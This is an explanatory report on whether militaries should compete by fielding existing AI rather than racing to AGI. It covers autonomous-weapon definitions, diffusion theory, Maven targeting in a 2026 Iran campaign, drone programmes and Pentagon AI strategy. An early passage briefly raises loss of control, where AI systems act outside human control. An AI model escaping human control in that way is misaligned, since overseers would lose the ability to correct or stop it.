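# Fielding Existing AI in the Military as an Alternative to Racing to AGI

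## What does it mean to compete by fielding existing AI?

A state that competes by fielding existing AI seeks a military advantage by putting AI that already works into routine use across its armed forces. The best-known alternative is to advance the technology as fast as possible, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions of AGI vary, and researchers have no agreed test for its arrival. The debate over which strategy to choose mostly concerns the United States and China, which lead the world in developing advanced AI.

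Existing AI means any AI that a force can use without a further advance in general capability, including some decades-old software. "Fielding" has an official meaning in the United States. The glossary of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reserves the word for placing a weapon in operational use, as opposed to testing it or trying it out in exercises. Adoption takes longer, because a force has adopted a technology only when ordinary units use it routinely and have the training, doctrine and supplies that it needs.

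### Two ways to compete

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier race is the competition to build more capable ones first. A state in that race spends on advanced chips, data centres, electricity, researchers and training runs. According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), American national security circles picture a sprint with a clear finish line, AGI, which the first country will reach within a few years. In the strongest version of this view, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival.

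Racing to AGI can waste the money spent on it if there turns out to be no point at which anyone wins, or if a rival copies the result a few months later. It can also end in catastrophe, because developers in a hurry may build systems they cannot control. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people either cannot regain it or can do so only with extreme losses.

The RAND paper contrasts the sprint with a marathon, a long effort to spread AI through a country, which it calls diffusion. Military fielding is narrower, but it also has no finish line and no single winner. The money goes to drones, munitions, sensors, radio links, testing, and teaching people to use what they receive. Much of the spending is inconspicuous. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, wants Congress to pay first for replacing the Pentagon's old computer networks, some of which still run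 on 1970s mainframes and cannot safely host advanced models. As a more visible example, The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The command, under a four-star officer, is to supply drones and robotic systems to all the services.

Success under this strategy is a matter of degree. It depends on whether ordinary units use the tools and whether they find targets sooner, miss less often or spend less per strike as a result. The possible failures are mostly familiar to armies, such as a weapon hitting civilians or its own side (fratricide), or a crisis between two armed states escalating faster than either wanted. Critics also fear an arms race in the weapons themselves. The tools may also not work. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon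 official, recounts a test in which marines hidden in a cardboard box crept up on an autonomous system without its sensors detecting them.

A military can also commit to a technology too early. In the 1950s the US Army broke up its regiments and formed "Pentomic" battle groups for a nuclear battlefield. Plummer says the change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions during that time. He wants the Pentagon to use AI aggressively where it is ready, but to put off redesigning the force around it. Someone can therefore favour fielding AI and still object to much of what people propose to field.

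### Three kinds of military AI

The most visible kind is autonomy in vehicles and weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the example of the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine. A person picks the target, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself. Drones and autonomous weapons are overlapping categories, though. Anews points out that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. One of these is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun the US Navy has had since 1980 to defend ships against missiles. In its automatic mode, it picks and shoots at incoming threats according to fixed rules. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have weapons of this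 general sort.

Decision support software analyses data and recommends actions or targets, but leaves the decision to a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which American commanders used in their campaign against Iran. The remaining kind of AI is for logistics and administration, such as software that forecasts how many spare engines a brigade will need next month or drafts routine paperwork. Plummer argues, mainly from evidence of commercial use, that AI has already proved itself in logistics, training, administration and intelligence analysis. Intelligence analysis is hard to classify because something an analyst labels in a photograph may soon become a target.

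The sorting matters in practice because the Department of Defense directive applies only to weapons. It does not cover unarmed vehicles or cyber tools, and on its face it also excludes a program that only recommends targets.

### One target, from detection to strike

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, divide the use of force into three stages. Leaders decide to start an operation, staffs work out what to hit, and operators use particular weapons against particular targets. AI can be used at each stage, but most of the current debate is about the last two.

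Suppose a surveillance drone is filming a forest road during a war. One frame shows part of a missile launcher under a net. Image-recognition software marks the shape and attaches a confidence score. An analyst could do the same, but couldn't watch three hundred video feeds at once. A decision-support system then compares the sighting with other evidence, such as intercepted radio signals and last week's satellite pictures. It places the launcher on a ranked list and may suggest which unit could reach it.

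Here an officer takes over. The officer has to establish that the object is a launcher and not a crane lorry, find out who else is on the road, and weigh the military value of the strike against the likely harm to civilians. International humanitarian law places these duties on the warring parties however good their software is. This is also the step where automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it, causes harm. An officer with sixty entries on the list and an hour to clear them may approve them all without examining any. Schneider came away from the interview with Horowitz thinking that generals who trust their dashboards too much are a bigger danger than killer drones.

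If the officer approves, a crew launches a drone and flies it towards the road using live video. Two kilometres short of the road, enemy jamming cuts the radio link. This makes an ordinary drone useless, but one with terminal guidance (software that steers it through the last stretch to a target already chosen) keeps the launcher in view and hits it. Other software may then compare pictures from before and after the strike to judge the damage.

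In another version of this mission, the commander gives the drone a square of forest, five kilometres on a side, and an instruction to attack any launcher it finds there. The airframe and camera are the same, and most of the code might be. A person has still authorised the mission and is answerable for it, but no person has picked the launcher, and the person who sent the drone may not know which vehicle it will hit or when.

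### In the loop, on the loop

That change of detail separates a semi-autonomous weapon from an autonomous one. Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a particular model of tank does not, so an order to destroy every tank of that model in a valley would make the weapon autonomous.

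Military writers more often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. When nobody can intervene, people often speak of a human "out of the loop", according to an explainer at Just Security. A later Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, roughly matches the first two terms to the Pentagon's categories.

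| Pentagon category | Loop term | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Selects the target or specific group | Bumblebee drone |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Watches, and can stop the attack | Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then cannot intervene | Israel's Harpy anti-radar drone, arguably |

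The two vocabularies match only roughly because they measure different things. A pilot who fires a radar-seeking missile at a known radar has used a semi-autonomous weapon, yet nobody supervises the missile after launch or can call it back. For this reason, Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop talk of loops altogether. He notes that his office deliberately left the phrase "human in the loop" out of the directive, which asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander's decision to authorise a mission can satisfy that standard. Horowitz is right about the wording, though he is defending his own office's text.

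Official statements still refer to a human in the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on an unpublished April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg's reporters read. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" and discusses future systems in which AI would start an action and a human would monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If Horowitz's reading is correct, the official was describing a practice that the Pentagon could change without violating its 2023 directive.

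How a force uses a weapon may also differ from what the weapon can do. The American company Anduril sells the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's category depends partly on a choice by the people who field it. An outsider cannot tell from the wreckage what they chose.

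Some cases are hard to classify even when the facts are fairly clear. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that software on board then appeared to pick the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. This could be called poorly aimed terminal guidance or tightly limited autonomy, and the glossary does not settle which. Just Security raises a similar question about whether drones may hunt tanks one by one if their formation scatters after a commander has approved an attack on it.

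Governments have not settled this either. In September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under a United Nations weapons convention agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without operator intervention. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thinks this wording is loose enough to include sensors and analysis software merely because they could supply information for a strike. Horowitz and Kahn are firm that decision-support systems are not weapons, but on Sari's reading some of them might have to pass the same legal reviews as weapons.

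### "Existing" is a moving line

The two strategies overlap because armed forces now use general-purpose models, the same products that the frontier race produces, as well as narrow software that does one job. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that orders the rapid onboarding of the most advanced models from several vendors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). One of the memorandum's aims is to make frontier models broadly available to national security staff without delay (Small Wars Journal, 2026). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the 2023 definitions may change.

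A frontier model becomes existing AI within months, so a military that buys each new release is fielding existing AI in the ordinary sense. Its money and demand also help to fund the next release. Such a military can come into conflict with its suppliers over how their models are used, which doesn't happen with a gun that runs on fixed rules. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

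The overlap is large in office work and decision support, where a model can sit in a data centre and answer questions, but small in weapons. A drone under jamming has to carry its software on board, which calls for something narrow and easy to test. Horowitz and Kahn say it is not yet clear what a large language model would add to an autonomous weapon, while it would greatly expand the testing needed to show that the weapon works. That judgement is about the present, and the overlap could change. Just Security describes Scale AI's plans for "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff, but finds it unclear where such systems would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

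Official vocabulary makes it even harder to tell fielding existing AI from pursuing AGI. When Hegseth announced the new command, he credited "superintelligence" with helping to make cheap precision weapons possible. He probably did not mean AGI or something beyond it, since the Trump administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its own term for artificial intelligence in general, as FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* explains.

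One way to tell the strategies apart in a budget is to check whether a purchase depends on AI getting better. Terminal guidance for drones is useful with today's software, while a training run for a larger general model is worthwhile only if the model turns out better than the last one. The June memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities to run future AI systems at scale, and those would serve either strategy.

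## Why might adoption matter more than invention?

Most of the theory for prioritizing spending on using AI over improving it comes from two political scientists. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University studies how new technologies change the economic ranking of countries. Michael Horowitz wrote a book on how new ways of fighting spread between militaries before he worked at the Pentagon. Both think the country that benefits most from a technology is often not the first to have it, but they disagree about who will benefit from AI.

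### Ding on general-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or the computer, keeps improving for decades, finds uses in most industries, and pays off fully only when other things change around it. In factories, the big gains from electricity came when each machine had its own motor, which required new machine tools and a new floor plan, and many owners put that off. American electrification took off only in the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb, as Ding and Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher at DeepMind, recount in *Engines of power* (2023).

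According to an older theory, great powers rise by dominating "leading sectors", the few new industries that grow fastest, early enough to collect something like monopoly profits, which then pay for their rise. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding re-examines the industrial revolutions and reaches a different conclusion. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss his cases in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply by Ding.

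Britain led the first industrial revolution. Ding told ChinaTalk, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that cotton, its most famous industry, mattered less than the slower spread of iron machinery through the whole British economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms put computers to wider use, and the productivity boom of the 1990s came in the United States.

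Ding attributes these differences to the supply of ordinary engineers. He calls the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure". In Britain it included night lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age it meant computer science degrees. He told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that a government that believed this would widen its pool of general engineers and link universities with industry. One that cared most about being first would put its money into advanced research and top experts.

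Ding also wrote the RAND paper on the "AI diffusion marathon", which is mostly about how the United States should carry out a national strategy for spreading AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also for RAND, Jackson (2026) proposes that countries measure the net benefit of AI, after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that adopts AI quickly and carelessly could fall behind one that takes longer.

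### Horowitz on armed forces

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to take up a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. Horowitz applies this theory, called adoption-capacity theory, to aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide bombing, which range from some of the most expensive weapons ever built to one of the cheapest.

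The two requirements favour different states. Rich, established powers keep their lead when a technology is expensive but fits existing habits. But if it is cheap and upsets careers and doctrine, an established power may do worse than a newcomer because it has more to dismantle. In the dissertation that preceded the book, Horowitz writes that states that cannot adopt an innovation can instead find a counter to it, form alliances or move towards neutrality.

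Organisational capacity is harder to measure than money. For terrorist groups, Horowitz used a group's age as a proxy, reasoning that organisations become rigid as they get older. Critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, objected that a group's size is a better guide to its flexibility. Scholars disagree about how to measure organisational capacity even in small clandestine groups, so it is probably harder still to measure in the Pentagon.

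### Electricity before and during the First World War

The Russian military pioneered one part of military electrification but did not gain the most from electrification overall. In 1904, during its war with Japan, it jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan had sent a delegation to study them in 1877. It also trained scientists, sponsored research and subsidised manufacturers.

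These efforts did not give Russia an electrified military. Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled people. It imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers, and could not make replacements when the war cut off supplies. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also did not know how to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russians. Ding and Dafoe cite two men who blamed the defeat largely on poor signals. One of them had been a chief signal officer in the US Army, so they may have overstated the role of signals, but the intercepted orders are hard to dismiss.

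Britain fought the same war with effective military radio and electric fire control. Its civilian industry was far stronger than Russia's. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. British radio intelligence tracked German submarines, and British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

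The US Navy's experience with radio shows that a strong industry is not enough for a military to adopt a technology quickly. The Navy had the opportunity to adopt radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully. In Horowitz's terms, the obstacle was organisational change. Senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority on board, because captains had largely made their own decisions at sea and radio let headquarters give them orders.

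Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia was too poor or too badly run to adopt anything. Russia did much better with them. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 in total. Russia still trailed Britain, but by less than it did in electrification.

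Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference to how many people each technology needed. A navy could train the few specialists that submarines required. Electrification needed electricians almost everywhere, and armed forces had to compete with civilian employers for them. Before the war, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

### What this implies for military AI

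Ding and Dafoe's lessons only partly support the proposal to compete by fielding existing AI. Electricity changed war through searchlights, telephones, radio and fire control, and later through factories that could mass-produce weapons, rather than through the rays of destruction that popular writers around 1900 expected. Ding and Dafoe similarly expect AI to matter less in weapons than in communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics. If they are right, a budget weighted towards autonomous drones, like a submarine programme, might show results quickly but would leave most of the force unchanged.

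They also think armed forces need a wide base of AI engineers more than they need star researchers or the most advanced systems. Most of those engineers work in civilian industry. The Pentagon cannot create the whole supply of engineers by buying weapons, but it can hire some of them and adopt commercial standards, as the US Army eventually did when it switched its coastal forts from direct current to the alternating current that civilian utilities used.

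They also warn against assuming that armed forces will adopt a technology as fast as researchers improve it. If AI spreads at electricity's pace, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. The Pentagon has taken up the idea of diffusion but wants it to happen much faster. According to FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026), the Pentagon's latest AI strategy rests on the premise that "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins", which replaces the race to AGI with a race to field AI. Ding's history gives little reason to think a military can speed up diffusion alone, since the Russian military tried hard to do so and failed.

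Ding and Horowitz disagree about who gains. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that if commercial firms continued to drive AI, it would probably spread quickly among the world's militaries and could narrow the gap between the United States and China, though computing costs might keep the most advanced systems out of reach for all but the wealthiest countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring some AI is different from adopting it widely, just as buying one dynamo is not electrification. They expect the leading militaries to keep or extend their advantage if they can also draw on a stronger civilian industry.

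This disagreement is partly about what counts as having AI. A small force can put image-recognition software on a cheap drone, which supports Horowitz's view. Using AI to run a whole army's sensors, staffs and supply lines is much more like electrification, and in that case Ding and Dafoe have the better argument.

### Several races at once

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of RAND do not choose between invention and adoption. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China:

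- to innovate, which includes the pursuit of AGI
- to integrate AI into national security organisations
- to integrate AI into the economy while managing the disruption
- to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that the rest of the world uses
- to the bottom, as each side cuts corners on safety, which both should avoid

Kahl and Mitre think the United States may have a narrow lead in innovation but is weaker in everything else. On national security, they complain that agencies do not get early access to the latest models, procurement is slow, and the government's culture resists change. Most of this is what Horowitz would call a lack of organisational capacity. They still want the government to make sure that AI companies have enough computing power and energy, and to protect their research from spies. They see military adoption as a neglected race, not a substitute for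 the frontier race. Their list does not show how much innovation would be worth giving up for better integration, a choice that a government with a limited budget faces.

A lead in invention may not last, which is one reason to put adoption first. Kahl and Mitre estimate that China's best models are only months behind American ones. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe how the gap closes. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and disclosed little about its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's outputs, a method called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its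 models.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, notably in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and know-how that nobody has fully written down. An armed force that has used a tool for years also has routines that are hard to copy, so a lead in adoption may last longer than a lead in AI models.

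Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, recommends a marathon over an all-out sprint to AGI. A marathon lets the United States speed up or slow down as events require, while a sprint might mean cutting back or scrapping programmes such as the next fighter aircraft or attack submarine. Webster made this case in August 2025, when he thought AGI was unlikely in the near term. His hedge works only if signs of a breakthrough come early enough for the United States to catch up.

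### Are the cases chosen to fit?

There have been only a few industrial revolutions, and Ding knew the outcome of each before he explained it. Daniel Drezner, who reviewed his book, complains that the theory is useful only in retrospect, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers have begun to measure this early, for example by counting how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who reviewed the book together, make a similar complaint about skills, that Ding infers a country had good training institutions because it did well. He concedes that he has not specified what makes these institutions effective.

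Japan is the best defence against the charge that Ding picked convenient cases. The leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States, but Japan did not. Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan's smaller population is a simpler explanation. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, because in the early 1990s its economy reached 71% of the size of America's and its output per person about 85%. By comparison, China's economy was around 65% of the size of America's when Ding wrote.

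People who accept the theory disagree about who is ahead. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China is far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity for diffusion. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues from much the same premise that China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Victor Seow, a historian who also reviewed Ding's book, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. Without an agreed measure, either side can claim to be ahead.

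Ding and Dafoe accept that possessing nuclear weapons mattered almost at once. They treat nuclear fission as a narrow technology with few military uses, which affects the balance of power differently from electricity. The case for putting adoption first therefore depends on whether AGI would be more like electricity or more like the bomb. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, grouped AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which is convincing for the software that armed forces now use. People who want to race to AGI have in mind a different technology that might bring a decisive strategic advantage, and we can't tell from the history of electricity whether they are right.

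### Are armies like economies?

Ding and Dafoe concede that the analogy between economies and armed forces is loose. A company that adopts a technology badly may lose customers to one that adopts it well, whereas military units nominally share a mission and get their money mainly from one source. It is also much harder to measure what a technology adds to a military unit's effectiveness. Ding and Dafoe rely partly on a study by Michael Beckley of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that more productive economies tended to produce more effective militaries. That supports their claim about factories, but it is weaker evidence that technologies spread among military units as they do among firms. Their evidence for that is the electricity case, and they acknowledge the limits of relying on a single case.

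### What if AI speeds up its own spread?

Unlike electricity, AI can write software and teach people how to use it, so it might shorten the delays that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might replace workers so quickly that its "self-replication" becomes the main driver of its diffusion. Ding does not address this in his reply to the reviewers. In the earlier article, however, he and Dafoe name autonomy as a feature that separates some AI from electricity and caution that the comparison may not hold in every respect.

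Arbel and Tokson doubt that an AI able to improve itself would give its first owner a lasting lead. They think such a lead would require exponential growth, which they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to prevent. They expect competitors to catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But their argument is about the pace of invention, and an army might still take years to adopt what is invented.

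Ding's theory is most open to challenge on skills. If AI can do the work of an average engineer, a broad base of engineers becomes less of an advantage. The country with the best model might also be able to install AI fastest, and the frontier race would then be partly a race to adopt. But the US Navy officers who resisted radio did so because it threatened their authority, and better engineering would not have changed their minds. AI will therefore probably shorten the technical part of military adoption more than the organisational part, which Horowitz's theory explains better than Ding's.

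## What has the United States fielded, and with what results?

The AI that American commanders use most in war helps headquarters staff find and rank targets. It is fast, and the 2026 war with Iran was its largest test. The Pentagon has done much worse at fielding autonomous drones in large numbers. The department reports fast-growing use of AI in its offices, but there is little public evidence of what that use saves.

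### How Maven produces a list of targets

Palantir, an American software company, produces the Maven Smart System, which has been in development since 2017. For most of that time, Maven relied on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). It now also uses frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude.

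Maven combines data about where enemy forces are, including radar signals, electronic communications and images from satellites and drones, into a single view of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It then gives commanders a prioritised list of targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user then selects an aircraft or other asset to attack the target, taking account of factors such as fuel, orders the strike in the same program and watches the effects on surveillance feeds.

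The newsletter Tech Brew reports that about 20 people in the Iran campaign apparently did the kind of target identification that took 2,000 intelligence analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison may overstate the software's effect, since Iraq was a ground invasion and Iran was an air campaign.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, now use Maven. A military can get a lot out of Maven by training staff in a few headquarters, without changing what most units do, which makes it more like a submarine than like electricity in Ding and Dafoe's terms.

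### What the Iran figures count

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They report a tempo more than double that of the opening phase of the Iraq invasion, and a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

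The Pentagon's own statements support the totals but describe them as targets struck rather than targets generated by AI. Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury* reports a briefing by Hegseth and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at which the figure was over 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. These may not be the same targets that AI generated, because some of the first day's missions were long bomber flights from the United States against fortified sites, which planners had presumably picked well in advance.

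On 8 April, Caine said that American forces had struck "more than 13,000 targets", according to LatestLY. The number of strikes may be higher, because a force may hit one target several times.

It is harder to establish how much of this was due to AI. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that, according to officials, the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct strike missions and Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens (fragments of text, often short words) a day. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said that over 13,000 strikes had "AI assistance". IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon also credited another company's model with a part in 2,000 strikes over 96 hours. "AI assistance" could describe both an analyst asking a chatbot to summarise a report and an analyst taking a target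 straight from Maven's list.

Caine's breakdown of the 13,000 targets is the best evidence that the software mattered. He said that more than 4,000 were "dynamic" targets, which appeared during the fighting, and that forces dealt with them immediately through rapid command-and-control systems. Planners could not have listed these targets before the war, so faster processing would have helped most with them.

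Steckler also gives a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official's figures for how many targets the military can process. Computer vision raised the number from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. But American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, so by the end Maven could have supplied around fifteen times as many targets as they were hitting. Something other than target processing must have limited the strikes, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. A better model would not have fixed a shortage of munitions, and the Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that operations in 2026 exposed the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks".

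### Did faster strikes bring success?

On 2 March, Hegseth said the war's aims were to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and to make sure it never has nuclear weapons (U.S. Army, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, 2026). On 8 April he said the military had achieved "every single objective", according to an official account published by Joint Base San Antonio.

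Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, disagrees. He finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not lead to strategic success or change how America fights. He compares counting targets to counting sorties and bombs in Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of progress in that war.

Later events fit Steckler's view better than Hegseth's. In November, Congress was still debating how to respond to possible renewed military action against Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A $67 billion request to fund operations related to the conflict was also pending before Congress.

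None of this proves that Maven failed at ranking targets, because the software does not choose a war's aims. A high count also does not prove that the targets were the right ones. The 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House claimed that all were legitimate military targets, but the Arms Control Association notes that news media reported destroyed civilian facilities, and the military opened an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab.

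### Replicator and the drones that followed

In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative, which promised "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler reports that it had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine and cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones there cost less than $1,000.

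Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. The Pentagon's leaders gave Replicator no budget line of its own because they thought it would move faster without a new bureaucracy. The money therefore came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe while another managed its munition.

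Replicator also came with no new doctrine, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. Even if it had fielded thousands of drones, units would not have adopted them.

The Pentagon has since bought at least one cheap drone quickly. SpektreWorks, a company that may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, which it reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. Steckler thinks this shows the value of small, specialised firms, though he says it is unclear how much SpektreWorks can expand production.

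The Drone Dominance programme, which began in December 2025, has a much larger target than Replicator had. The Pentagon wants about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That is about $3,000 per drone. The Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner won the first phase by more than ten points on a 100-point scale, with a drone that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable.

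The cable defeats radio jamming without requiring the drone to steer itself, so the Pentagon could meet its drone target while fielding little AI. Steckler expects something like this, with many cheap piloted drones and far fewer large autonomous ones. The autonomous drones would be large because a large aircraft can carry the sensors and computers that autonomy needs.

### The AI Acceleration Strategy

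In January 2026 the Pentagon published its *AI Acceleration Strategy*, which names seven "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI
- Agent Network, which applies AI agents to battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes
- Ender's Foundry, for simulations that use AI
- Open Arsenal, to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons faster
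- Project Grant, which applies AI to deterrence
- GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models
- Enterprise Agents, for AI agents that do administrative work

The projects cover all the kinds of military AI described earlier, and several depend on general-purpose models. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations, and by mid-August it had made no statement about the projects' status, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They think the demonstrations mattered because they would have shown whether the strategy had produced real capability or had only sped up the delivery of systems that the Pentagon cannot yet adopt at scale.

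The strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. In June, President Trump's memorandum on national security AI set a similar one-month limit. The rule addresses the mismatch between AI companies, which release new models every few months, and Pentagon purchasing, which often takes years. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

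But when a new model arrives every few months, the people who use it have to keep adjusting. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the rush could defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust and avoid a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. Steckler reports that in 2024, when US Navy ships were fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. The strategy also created a board that can waive some testing rules, which may make this problem worse.

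Computing power is another constraint. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told DefenseScoop that his biggest fear was not being able to keep up with the military's demand for the technology, rather than the adversary.

### Office work, logistics and maintenance

GenAI.mil and similar tools are the easiest to field because users need only a computer and an account. The Pentagon says its AI use has risen by 1,775%, but less than half of its employees use AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). If the increase is in the number of users, fewer than 3% of employees used AI at the start. If it is in the amount of use, a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Rogelberg adds that the quality of the resulting work is still unclear.

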